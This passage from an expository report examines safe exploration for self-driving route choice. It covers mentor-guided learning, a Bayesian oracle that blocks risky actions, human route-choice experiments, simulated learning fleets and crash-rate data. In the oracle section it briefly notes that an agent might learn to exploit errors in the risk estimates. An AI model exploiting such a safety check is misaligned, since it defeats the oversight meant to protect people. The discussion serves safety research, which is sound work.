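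Requests can become rare only if the mentor's behaviour has a simple enough pattern. One sufficient condition is that his policy comes from a known class with finite VC dimension and that situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that forbid a road when the snow is deeper than some fixed figure has dimension 1, because such a rule can allow or forbid any one depth but can't forbid two centimetres and allow ten. A mentor whose advice changes from street to street without any pattern doesn't belong to such a class.

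Under this condition, a fairly natural algorithm works. The agent weights the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It occasionally asks for help at random to keep the weights accurate. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

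The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions have permanent effects and who must also earn a reward. It compares the agent and the mentor over separate histories from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins itself on the first day, the comparison counts the reward it loses on every later day. The number of requests grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The figures below leave out constants.

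| Features describing each trip | Requests in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 6,600 |

The agent has to ask for help in every region of possible situations, and the number of regions multiplies with each added feature. Daily driving needs many features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. It also learns nothing from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe, such as a near miss.

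Cohen and colleagues designed a mentored agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor and hands over less and less often. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that kept exploring for themselves until they fell into traps. It handed over on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, and it can still cause a disaster by acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

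All these guarantees depend on what the mentor knows. They ensure only that the agent will be about as safe as the mentor, who doesn't have to be the best possible driver. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

In the two-road example, a neighbour who has commuted on the short road for a year without a crash would be a poor mentor, because a crash-free year is weak evidence that the road is safe. A useful mentor needs better evidence, such as the crash record of everyone who has used the road. The mentor also has to pay attention, which the operator in the Uber test car did not do. This is easier for route choice than for control of the car, because the car can ask the mentor before it leaves the driveway.

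### Blocking options that look too dangerous

Early forum work on bandits with catastrophes does not use a mentor. It assumes that the learner already has a usable estimate of each arm's risk, and that one arm carries no risk. The car has no usable estimate for the short road.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a system could produce such estimates and use them to block dangerous actions. The system starts with a list of theories about the world and updates the probability it assigns to each as results come in. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but nobody knows which. Most of them may underestimate the danger, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the right one. A cautious system therefore blocks an action if any sufficiently credible theory puts its risk above the limit.

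The system ranks theories by belief to decide which are credible. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list permanently. As long as it is on the list, the highest estimate there is never lower than the true theory's.

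The test uses an "exploding bandit" with ten arms and episodes of up to 25 steps. The agent can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024, determines how much each feature adds to the average reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. Before each step, a rule blocks every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit, and the episode also ends if no arm is left. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes.

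| How the rule estimates the chance of an explosion | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance, which no real system would know | Almost none under a strict limit, many under a 10% limit | Generally higher than with the average estimate |
| Average over all theories, weighted by belief | None under a strict limit, frequent under a looser one | Generally lower than with the true chance |
| Highest estimate on a short list of theories ($\alpha$ near 1) | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then reduced by early deaths |
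| Highest estimate on a long list ($\alpha$ near 0) | Few | Low, because the rule blocks almost every arm |
| Estimate of the one theory with the highest product of belief and predicted risk | Few | Low |

A loose limit on the risk per step is unsafe even if the agent knows the risk exactly. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying by the end.

With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the guarantee also requires $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000 for 95% confidence. In the test, the rule blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0. Mid-range values gave results similar to the average estimate's, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer.

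The exploding bandit is still easier than the two roads. Its arms share one hidden pattern, so a reward from a permitted arm gives some information about a blocked one. Every reward also shows how close the arm came to exploding, whereas a crash-free trip doesn't show how close the car came to crashing.

With a limit of one in 10,000, both the average and the cautious rule would block the short road on the first morning, and the car would learn nothing more about it. Someone else would have to make about 2,200 crash-free trips there before the average rule allowed the car to use the road, and about 3,700 before the cautious rule did at 95% confidence. These numbers are far below the 30,000 trips that a pessimistic learner needed earlier, but only because the list of theories contains two crash rates. If the road's true rate were one in 2,000, which matches neither theory, the guarantee would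 not apply.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. Nobody could list every theory of the real world, so a practical system would have to approximate its beliefs and search quickly for the most alarming credible theory. An agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates. A theory that fits all the data can still imply that harmless actions are dangerous. The researchers suggest correcting this with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

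### What each method must know before the first trip

These methods avoid the Heaven or Hell problem because each one starts with knowledge that the agent in that problem doesn't have, not because they learn faster.

| Method | What it must know beforehand | What that means for the short road |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted region | A harmless way to abstain, familiar conditions in which driving pays, and a ceiling on how fast danger rises with strangeness | How different the road is from safe ones, and how much worse that could make it |
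| Asking a mentor, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues | A mentor who is almost always safe, the class his policy belongs to, and a measure of similarity | Someone who knows whether the road is dangerous |
| Mentee | A trustworthy mentor, and prior beliefs that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy | The same person, and a list of theories that includes the truth |
| Bandits with catastrophes | A usable risk estimate for every arm, and one arm without risk | The road's approximate crash rate |
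| Blocking by credible theories | A list of theories that includes the true one, and a definition of harm | Every crash rate the road might have |

Some of these methods need a riskless option, and the known road is close to one. Everything in the last column has to come from outside the car.

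## Experiments with human drivers and simulated fleets

People learn their way to work mostly by driving it, so experiments with human drivers show how a learner copes with little information beyond its own trips. Researchers have also studied the same daily choice in simulated fleets, where many cars learn at once. Both kinds of experiment mostly measure delay.

### Eleven days on real roads

*Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information on Driver Route Choice Behavior* (Wang and Rakha, 2020) describes an experiment in which 20 people drove around Blacksburg and Christiansburg, Virginia. Each driver made five trips on each of 11 weekdays and chose between two routes for every trip, for a total of 1,100 choices. The researchers asked them to drive as if they were commuting. On ten of the days, the drivers chose after seeing recent travel times for both routes, sometimes as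 an average and sometimes as a range.

This made them roughly like the globally informed commuter, who hears about a road even on days when he doesn't use it. Wang and Rakha compared them with drivers in a 2012 experiment who made the same trips without such information. The informed drivers' rate of choosing the faster route was about 10% higher on average, and up to 15% higher in the first two trials. The difference shrank as the uninformed drivers gained experience.

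The comparison is loose. The two experiments took place in different years, and nine of the 20 informed drivers had already driven these routes in the earlier one. They can't have remembered much, though, because in a questionnaire before the test the participants judged travel times correctly only 38% of the time on average.

Of the nine people who did both experiments, five chose the faster route more often with information and four chose it less often. All four were between 55 and 75 years old. One liked the scenery on rural roads, one cared most about the number of intersections, one avoided traffic lights, and one preferred not to switch.

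Drivers also tended to stay on a familiar but slower route, and this did not fade over the 11 days, whether or not they had information. A bandit learner who knew both travel times would have no reason to do that, so ignorance of the other route only partly explains why people stay on the usual one.

Wang and Rakha define the logical choice as the faster route, a definition that doesn't account for danger. On one of the five trips, the faster route took 15.8 minutes, mostly on a back road with a lot of curves, and the alternative took 18.2 minutes, mostly on a rural highway. Their definition would classify a driver as illogical if she chose the highway because the curves worried her.

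### Fifty commutes on a screen

In *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior*, Liu (2022) had 57 car commuters make 50 route choices on a computer. The three routes took about 33, 35 and 37 minutes on average. The quickest was also the least predictable, taking from 24 to 43 minutes.

In the first 30 rounds, participants learned only their arrival time on the route they chose, as in a bandit problem. In the last 20 rounds, they could click a button to see predicted times for all three routes, with an error of about 10%. In the last 10, participants who had set out on either of the two urban routes also saw a prediction at the junction where those routes split.

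Liu treated the first ten rounds as practice and left out four people whose answers about their habits didn't match their choices. Of the remaining 53, 22 took the same route more than 16 times in rounds 11 to 30. Once predictions were available, only two did.

Those two hardly looked at the predictions. Between them they clicked the button five times in their first 20 opportunities and once in the next 20, while the groups with weaker habits looked in more than half of the rounds on average. In the commuter model, a globally informed driver takes in every result he is offered. These two nearly stopped looking, so they could have missed a change on another road even though checking took only a click.

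It is less clear that they were making a mistake. The bonus depended partly on never being late, and participants chose their own departure times. Anyone who left early enough could be on time by any of the three routes, so finding the fastest one brought little reward.

### Driving fast after an accident

*The fast and the furious* (Goldbach, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) included accidents, but its participants chose a speed rather than a route. In groups of eight, 47 students decided 100 times whether to drive fast or slowly. Those who arrived earned 1 unit for driving slowly or 2 for driving fast, and those who had an accident earned nothing in that round. Each student saw only the result of their own choice.

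The students drove fast in 52% of rounds, and 57% of all trips ended in an accident. Together with their average earnings of 59.5 units, these figures imply that accidents ended about 68% of fast trips and 45% of slow ones. Fast trips still earned slightly more on average, about 0.63 units compared with 0.55 for slow trips.

An accident while driving fast is evidence against driving fast, but the students reacted to it only slightly. In the statistical model that Goldbach and colleagues fitted to the choices, a student who would have a 70% chance of driving fast again after a safe fast trip has about a 66% chance after an accident. An accident on a slow trip had a much larger effect. It raises a student's chance of switching to fast from, for example, 30% after a safe slow trip to about 50%.

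Goldbach and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people respond to any bad result by doing the opposite next time, and some believe that an accident is less likely just after one has happened (the gambler's fallacy). A bandit learner's behavior partly resembles the first pattern, because a bad result lowers its estimate for the option it has just used, but it does not treat a recent accident as making another less likely.

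These students lost very little by crashing. At the experiment's exchange rate, an accident cost a fast driver 14 euro cents, and the student set out again in the next round. Accidents happened on more than half of all trips. Real crashes are rarer and far worse, and Goldbach and colleagues acknowledge that people might see them quite differently.

### Rare outcomes and hot stoves

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) describes an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues that offered people either $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. One group read these odds. The other group drew results from both options as often as they liked and then made one choice for money. The group that drew results took the gamble much more often than the group that read the odds, as if the 20% chance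 of getting nothing hardly mattered. When the amounts were losses, the group that drew results took the gamble much less often, which again suggests that they gave little weight to the 20% outcome, in this case losing nothing.

One possible cause is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who draws seven results from the $4 option has a 21% chance of never seeing the zero. On the dangerous short road, 78% of drivers would get through a whole year without a crash. If drivers judged the road only by their own records, those 78% would put its risk at zero, and the other 22% would put it at one in 250 or higher, at least four times the true figure. The estimates would be right on average, but most drivers would think the road safer than it is.

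A greedy bandit learner that compares plain averages has this problem, but the Bayesian car in the two-road example does not, because it starts by assigning some probability to a road being dangerous and lowers that probability slowly.

The other possible cause is that people give recent results more weight than old ones. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, build this into the human drivers in their simulation of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. After a trip of $t$ minutes on a route, the driver's expected time $c$ for that route becomes

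$$c_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,c + 0.2\,t.$$

A bad result has only about a tenth of its original influence after ten trips. A learner can instead count all its trips equally, but a designer might want old results to lose influence if the roads keep changing.

Part of the difference between learning from experience and learning from a description remains even when neither outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch ran two experiments using gambles with two outcomes, each with a 50% chance. When people had learned the outcomes by trying the options, they gambled more for gains than for losses. When they had read a description, they gambled more for losses than for gains in one experiment and showed no clear difference in the other.

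In the "hot stove" effect, a learner avoids an option after an early bad result and so never finds out that the result was just bad luck. The commuter who gives up the random road for good is an example. Wang and Rakha mention the effect as a reason why people avoid variable options that might be better for them, and credit it to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

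The choices in Virginia fit this pattern. At first, drivers were quite willing to take the faster route when it was also more variable. After the first two trials with ranges, they became less willing and preferred a faster route that was also reliable. But with 20 drivers and only five such trials each, other explanations are possible.

The Csömör formula shows how avoidance keeps a bad memory alive. The expected time for a route changes only when the driver uses it. Each simulated driver chooses route $i$ with probability

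$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta c_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta c_k}},$$

where $\beta$ is a negative number that measures how strongly he prefers shorter trips. Suppose that $\beta$ is $-0.5$, the middle of the range used for Csömör, and that he expects both his routes to take 20 minutes. One of them then takes 40 minutes because of a jam. His expected time for it rises to 24 minutes, and his chance of choosing it drops from 50% to 12%. If every later trip takes 20 minutes again, he needs eight more trips on that route before his chance of choosing it climbs back above 40%. He takes it so rarely at first that this takes about 34 working days on average.

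Among bandit learners, the hot stove effect is strongest in greedy ones and weaker in a driver who follows the Gittins index. It is much weaker in UCB, because the range of plausible rewards for an unused road widens until the road is worth another try.

The usual objection to the hot stove effect, that people avoid an option on too little evidence, mostly doesn't apply to crashes. One crash on the short road makes it almost certain that the road is the dangerous kind, whereas one slow day is poor evidence that a road is slow. The rule that removes a road after its first crash deliberately produces the same avoidance. The larger problem for human drivers is that most people who use a dangerous road haven't crashed there yet.

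### How the simulators work

In the experiments with routes, each driver's results did not depend on what the other participants chose. Researchers simulate whole towns because drivers on a real network affect each other's results. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents software for such simulations. It takes a road map and a list of drivers, each with a fixed origin, destination and departure time. Every simulated day, each driver picks one of a few routes and keeps to it until the end of the trip. The traffic simulator SUMO then moves all the vehicles through the streets and records how long each trip took.

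At first all the drivers are human, and they spend 100 days or more learning which routes suit them. Some then switch to automated cars, which differ from human drivers only in how they choose routes. These cars use reinforcement learning. Before choosing, a car sees which routes earlier vehicles took that morning, and afterwards it gets a reward based on travel times. A selfish car's reward counts only its own time, but a designer can also reward a car for reducing other drivers' delays, or even for causing them. After training, the cars stop experimenting and the researchers measure the result.

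*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard test, built with RouteRL, for comparing algorithms on the same 29 real road networks. Twenty-eight are in the region around Paris and one is in Ingolstadt, Germany.

### One car learns quickly, ten get in each other's way

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial network with two routes and 22 drivers. Cars on the shorter route have to give way at a junction to cars from the longer one. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the shorter route and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. Both patterns are stable because no driver can save time by switching alone.

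When one human driver switched to an automated car, all the algorithms tested quickly learned to take the route most drivers used. The results were much worse with ten automated cars. These cars started from the pattern in which everyone used the shorter route, and trained for 8,000 simulated days, or more than 20 years. Five of the seven algorithms never settled on the shorter route. With those five, the average trip for all 22 drivers took between 67 and 72 seconds, so everyone would have been better off on the longer route. The other two learned to use the shorter route, but needed thousands of days. Some algorithms already had trouble with three to five learning cars.

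In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) use the same network to show how cars affect each other's travel times. They rerun a simulated morning with one car removed and compare everyone's travel times. In one case, an automated car on the longer route delayed a car on the shorter route by 21 seconds. Another car on the longer route delayed it by 9.6 seconds, despite setting out later.

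A trip on this network normally takes less than a minute, so 21 seconds is a large error in the first car's record for the shorter route. Another car's choice caused the error, and if the first car responds by trying the longer route, it may delay others in the same way.

Such disturbances are common even when each car experiments rarely. Suppose each of ten automated cars picks one of two routes at random on 10% of mornings and otherwise takes the shorter one. Each car then takes the longer route on 5% of mornings. For any one car, the chance that at least one of the other nine takes the longer route on a given morning is $1-0.95^{9}$, or 37%.

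The bandit models in the earlier sections assume that each road has a fixed average reward $\mu_a$. With several learners, the average for one car is $\mu_a(u)$, where $u$ lists the routes the other cars take that day. Since the other cars are learning too, $u$ changes over time. The rewards a car has already observed may then reflect outdated traffic patterns, and the standard regret guarantee for UCB doesn't apply. A single learner doesn't have this problem because the other drivers' route choices have already stabilized.

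The problem got worse when Psarou and colleagues let the simulated human drivers occasionally change routes as well. Even the two successful algorithms then ended up with most traffic on the longer route, and the average trip took 70 seconds with one and 72 seconds with the other.

Goldbach and colleagues' speed experiment had the same structure but included accidents, and each additional fast driver raised the risk for everyone in the group. The group would have earned most if all eight students had driven slowly, but a driver who cares only about his own earnings has a reason to speed up until six of the eight are driving fast. A student who learned that slow driving was risky was therefore partly learning how the other seven drove.

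### What fleets do to travel times in real towns

The study of Csömör had 1,200 drivers, of whom 377 switched to automated cars after 1,000 days. The cars learned for another 5,000 days, and the human drivers could react during the last 2,000. The table shows how average travel times changed, by the cars' objective.

| Aim of the automated cars | Their own travel time | Human drivers' travel time | All drivers |
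|---|---|---|---|
| Save their own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Save their own time and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Save everyone's time equally | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Delay human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish cars benefited but left people slightly worse off. The cars that aimed to reduce everyone's travel time increased it overall. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the aim is hard to learn. A likely reason is that a single car's route has little effect on the average for all drivers, so that average gives little information about whether the car's choice helped.

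Even the selfish cars' gain may depend heavily on how the human drivers are simulated. With $\beta$ at $-0.5$, a simulated driver in Csömör who has two routes and knows that one is a minute slower still picks the slower one on 38% of days. The routes there take between one and three minutes on empty roads, so a minute is a big difference. Cars will do well against such drivers just by taking the faster route more consistently.

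In URB, the human drivers choose the route they expect to be fastest, and the learning cars do much worse. Akman and colleagues tested four algorithms in three towns with 222 to 1,035 drivers, 40% of them in automated cars. The cars trained for 6,000 days, or 24 working years. The table gives average trip times in minutes from the best of three runs.

| Town | All drivers before the change | Automated cars, best learning algorithm | Automated cars, random choice | Automated cars, fixed rule |
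|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.01 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.37 |

The fixed rule, which always takes the route that would be quickest on empty roads, beat every learning algorithm in all three towns. Learning cars improved on the earlier travel times of human drivers only in St. Arnoult, in two of the three runs with one algorithm.

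According to the URB paper, human drivers' trips became longer in all cases. In St. Arnoult, they lengthened from 3.15 to about 3.25 minutes. In Ingolstadt, however, the human averages of 4.20 and 4.22 minutes were almost the same as the 4.21 minutes before the change.

Human drivers may lose more time while the cars are still training. In Ingolstadt, they lost between 0.67 and 1.22 minutes per trip during training, depending on the algorithm. They also lost 0.55 minutes when the cars followed the fixed rule, so learning can account for only part of the loss, but that part falls on people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

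The benefit of an automated car also depends on how many others are on the road. In the RouteRL simulation of Manhattan, automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers whatever aim the cars were given, but their advantage was smaller when they made up 20% of traffic than when they made up 12.5%. A result from a small trial fleet may therefore not hold for a large one.

### Making cars count the delay they cause

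Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues try to solve the learning problem by changing the reward. Each automated car $j$ receives

$$r_j=-t_j-\beta\sum_{i\ne j}\tanh\!\left(t_i-t_i^{(-j)}\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the travel time of car $i$ and $t_i^{(-j)}$ is what it would have been without car $j$. Here $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how much the delay to others counts. The function tanh is close to its input for small values and never exceeds 1.

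On the two-route network, having the automated cars count the delays they caused each other worked very well. UCB was one of three algorithms tested. With UCB, the average trip for all 22 drivers took about 65 seconds when the automated cars were selfish and about 55, close to the best possible, when they also counted delays to each other. A car that tries the longer route is then penalized for holding up the others, so it stops trying that route sooner, and the others get steadier results to learn from. It helps that on this network, the best route for each car is also the best for everyone.

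The improvement was almost zero on a real map. In Saint-Arnoult, ten of 111 drivers switched to automated cars that learned with UCB for 300 days. When the cars counted delays to all drivers, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, or less than 0.02%. The ten cars together saved 7.2 seconds, nearly all of it on one car's trip. When the cars counted only delays to each other, total travel time was about a second higher than with selfish cars.

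This reward would also be difficult to use outside a simulator. The researchers calculate $t_i^{(-j)}$ by running the same morning again without car $j$, which nobody can do on a real street. Because tanh levels off quickly, delaying another driver by 21 seconds counts hardly more than delaying her by three. If a designer treated a crash as a very long delay in the same term, it would count about as much as a short wait at a junction.

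### Crashes are missing from the score

All of these fleet studies evaluate routes by travel time, and URB also reports speed and distance, but none of them measures crashes. The 2026 simulation of incidents on a shared link, described in the section on road segments, also counts an incident only as lost time. Psarou, Akman and colleagues list accidents among the rare events in real traffic that their simulator does not capture.

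They also doubt that cars can learn everything they need in a simulator, because existing models of human route choice are too crude. If so, the cars would have to do some of their learning on real streets, where the number of training days matters a lot. The automated cars in St. Arnoult, the smallest of the three URB towns, made about 530,000 trips during training. If only 1% of such trips used roads like the dangerous short road, we would expect about five serious crashes before the fleet finished learning.

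Adding a crash penalty to the reward would not be enough, because one car's choice can change the risk for others as well as their travel time. In the speed experiment, everyone's accident risk depended on how many people drove fast. If risk on the short road similarly rose with traffic, even 30,000 crash-free trips made while few cars used it would not show that the road is safe for a whole fleet. A fleet that moved there because of that record could make the road dangerous.

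## What crash records and driverless fleets show about road risk

The simulated fleets in the last section had no crashes to learn from, but public roads have long crash records. A car can therefore learn from other drivers' experience of a road before using it for the first time.

### Rates, miles and kinds of harm

The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) divides the casualties on each type of road by the traffic there. The table shows the resulting rates for 2024. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show how far a car could drive on each type of road for the same expected harm as ten miles on a rural road.

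| Type of road | Deaths per billion vehicle miles | All casualties per billion vehicle miles | Miles for equal deaths | Miles for equal casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1.3 | 72 | 48 | 40 |
| Rural road | 6.3 | 287 | 10 | 10 |
| Urban road | 4.7 | 675 | 13 | 4 |

The expected harm on a route is the sum of each stretch's length times its rate of harm per mile. Ten miles of rural road carry 63 expected deaths per billion trips and 30 miles of motorway carry 39, so the motorway is safer even at three times the distance. A 60-mile motorway route carries 78, which makes it more dangerous than the rural road.

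These rates are also a check on the two-road example. Across all British roads, about 87 people were killed or seriously injured per billion vehicle miles. At that rate, a 12-mile commute has a risk of roughly one in a million, the same as the known road. England's motorways and main A roads have a lower rate, 19.9 per billion miles, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN* (2026) by ORR, the regulator that monitors them. If the dangerous short road is ten miles long, its rate is over a thousand times the British average, while the types of road in the table differ by a factor of about five for deaths and nine for casualties. Individual streets can differ by more than these averages, but a car on ordinary roads would usually be looking for much smaller differences than the one in the example.

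Whether rural or urban roads are more dangerous depends on which harm is counted. In Britain, rural roads have the higher death rate, but urban roads have the higher casualty rate. American figures show a similar pattern. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reports 1.56 deaths per 100 million miles in rural areas and 1.01 in urban ones. But in TxDOT's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates*, which covers all reported crashes in Texas in 2023, two-lane roads had 98 crashes per 100 million miles in rural areas and 218 in urban ones. A car that counted every crash equally would learn faster, because minor crashes are common, but it might learn to prefer roads with higher death rates.

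The comparison between rural and urban roads also depends on whose deaths are counted. Pedestrians and cyclists make up 29% of urban deaths in the IIHS figures and 8% of rural ones. Without them, the rural death rate is about twice the urban rate instead of one and a half times. The case for city streets is therefore stronger for a car designed to protect only its passengers, even though the car is more likely to kill a pedestrian there.

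Road risk changes over time too. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports in *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* that the urban death rate rose by 41% between 2014 and 2023 while the rural rate fell by 10%. In Scotland, the rate for collisions of all severities fell by almost three quarters between 2005 and 2024, according to Transport Scotland's *Reported collisions by road type and severity*. Old crashes should therefore count for less than recent ones.

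Crash maps can show crashes per kilometre of road or crashes per kilometre driven, but only the second measures the risk to a driver. iRAP's *Britain’s 2025 Crash Risk Mapping Results Released* describes maps that sort British routes into five bands by each measure. Suppose one road has ten crashes per kilometre a year and carries ten million vehicles, while another has two and carries half a million. A highway authority can prevent more crashes by improving the busy road, but a driver's risk per kilometre is four times as high on the quiet one.

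### A risk score for each street in Ohio

Skaug and Nojoumian (2026), in *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, turn crash reports into directions for a car. They use 3.3 million Ohio crashes from January 2013 to February 2025, match each one to a road segment and adjust for traffic. If segment $e$ is $\ell_e$ miles long, carries $\mathrm{ADT}_e$ vehicles on an average day and had $c_e$ crashes in $T$ days, its crash rate is

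$$r_e=\frac{c_e}{\ell_e \times \mathrm{ADT}_e \times T}.$$

For example, a half-mile street with 4,000 vehicles a day has about eight million vehicle miles of traffic in 4,000 days. If 16 crashes happen in that time, the rate is two per million vehicle miles.

The paper also assigns each crash a cost based on severity, using US government figures that run from $11,900 for a crash without injuries to $11.3 million for a fatal one. One fatal crash therefore counts as much as about 950 crashes without injuries. On the half-mile street, adding one fatal crash to sixteen minor ones would multiply the total cost by about 60. This is a sensible way to value harm, but it makes a short street's score depend heavily on whether a fatal crash, which is very rare, happened there. The paper's printed formula for ranking streets uses the plain crash rate, so it is unclear how much these costs affect the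 final scores.

The next step converts each rate into a percentile $p_e$ between 0 and 1. The navigation software then divides the segment's ordinary travel time or distance by $1-k\,p_e$, where $k$ sets how much safety matters. With $k=1$, a segment at the 50th percentile counts as twice as long, and one at the 90th counts as ten times as long. The method penalizes crash risk but sets no limit on it, so a large enough saving in time can still put the car on a dangerous road.

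Skaug and Nojoumian tested this on 56 busy commuting routes in Ohio. At the median, the safer route had a risk score 10.8% lower than the standard route and took 21 seconds longer. The averages were higher, at 22.5% and 142 seconds, because a few routes changed a great deal. The largest reduction in risk score was 73%, and at least a quarter of the routes had no reduction. They also report that 19 of the safer routes were shorter than the originals, but according to their table of results, at most 14 could have been.

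A lower score does not guarantee a lower chance of crashing. The score for a route is the average percentile per mile, so a route twice as long can have the same score with twice the exposure. Percentiles also do not reflect how much crash rates differ. A residential street at the 75th percentile of its class has nearly five times the crash rate of one at the 50th, but its score is only one and a half times as high. The test also evaluated the routes with the same scores the software had used to choose them, and did not check whether drivers on the lower-scoring routes had fewer crashes.

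The underlying data have large gaps. Only 30% of the segments in Ohio's road inventory had traffic counts, and a statistical model estimated the rest. The model explained 92% of the variation in traffic overall but only 25% on ramps. Errors in the traffic estimates carry into the risk estimates, since halving a street's estimated traffic doubles its calculated crash rate. About 95% of the mapped network still had no risk value, so the software gave those segments the median for their type of road. On most streets, the risk value would therefore reflect only the type of road. Skaug and Nojoumian also cite a review in which almost 27% of police reports had the wrong location, which can place a crash on a parallel street.

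The published crash rates appear to be wrong, since the median motorway segment has 884 crashes per million miles, against a national average of 1.9. The researchers describe the calculation as crashes divided by daily traffic, so they may have left out the division by the number of days, which would produce an error of about this size. This would not change the ranking, because every segment's rate would be wrong by the same factor. The ranking has a separate discrepancy. The researchers say they ranked streets within each class of road, which would put every class's median near 0.5. The reported medians instead run from 0.06 to 0.81 and rise with the classes' crash rates, as they would if the software had ranked all roads together. Ranking all roads together would be the better method for choosing between a motorway and a back road.

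### A prior that the car did not have to earn

Even a rough crash record can show that a first trip on the short road is safe enough, which none of the learning rules could do alone. In the two-road example, the car started by assuming an even chance that the short road was dangerous, so its first trip there carried a risk of one in 2,000. If crash records instead show that only one in a thousand such roads is dangerous, the risk of the first trip, averaged over the two possibilities, falls to about two in a million. With a limit of one in 10,000, a rule based on average risk would let the car take the short road on the first morning.

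The road's own crash record would be even better evidence. If the road is the dangerous kind and carries 5,000 cars a day, it should have about five serious crashes daily, and the chance of a given day passing without one is below 1%. One commuter would need 20 years to make 5,000 trips, and the first section showed how little one year of trips changes the belief about the road.

Crash records describe human drivers, which Skaug and Nojoumian call a fundamental limitation of their method. In the IIHS figures, speeding played a part in 28% of rural deaths and 29% of urban deaths, and about three in ten drivers who died were over the usual US alcohol limit. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit avoids both risks in its own driving, but it can still crash with a speeding or drunk human driver. It may also fail in places that people handle easily. Only the crash records of driverless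 cars can show how far the human records apply to them.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

The largest such record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies that its cars were in about three such crashes. The city results in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates, which are rounded.

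| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Serious crashes involving Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 |

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault and whether or not the injured person was inside the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000.

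The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, where it predicts 169. This makes it harder to turn a human crash record into a prior for a driverless car. If two streets have equal human crash rates, but all the crashes on the first happen at intersections and all those on the second are rear-end collisions, the second is about 14 times as dangerous as the first for a Waymo car, assuming these reductions apply on every street.

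### An outside check, and the objections

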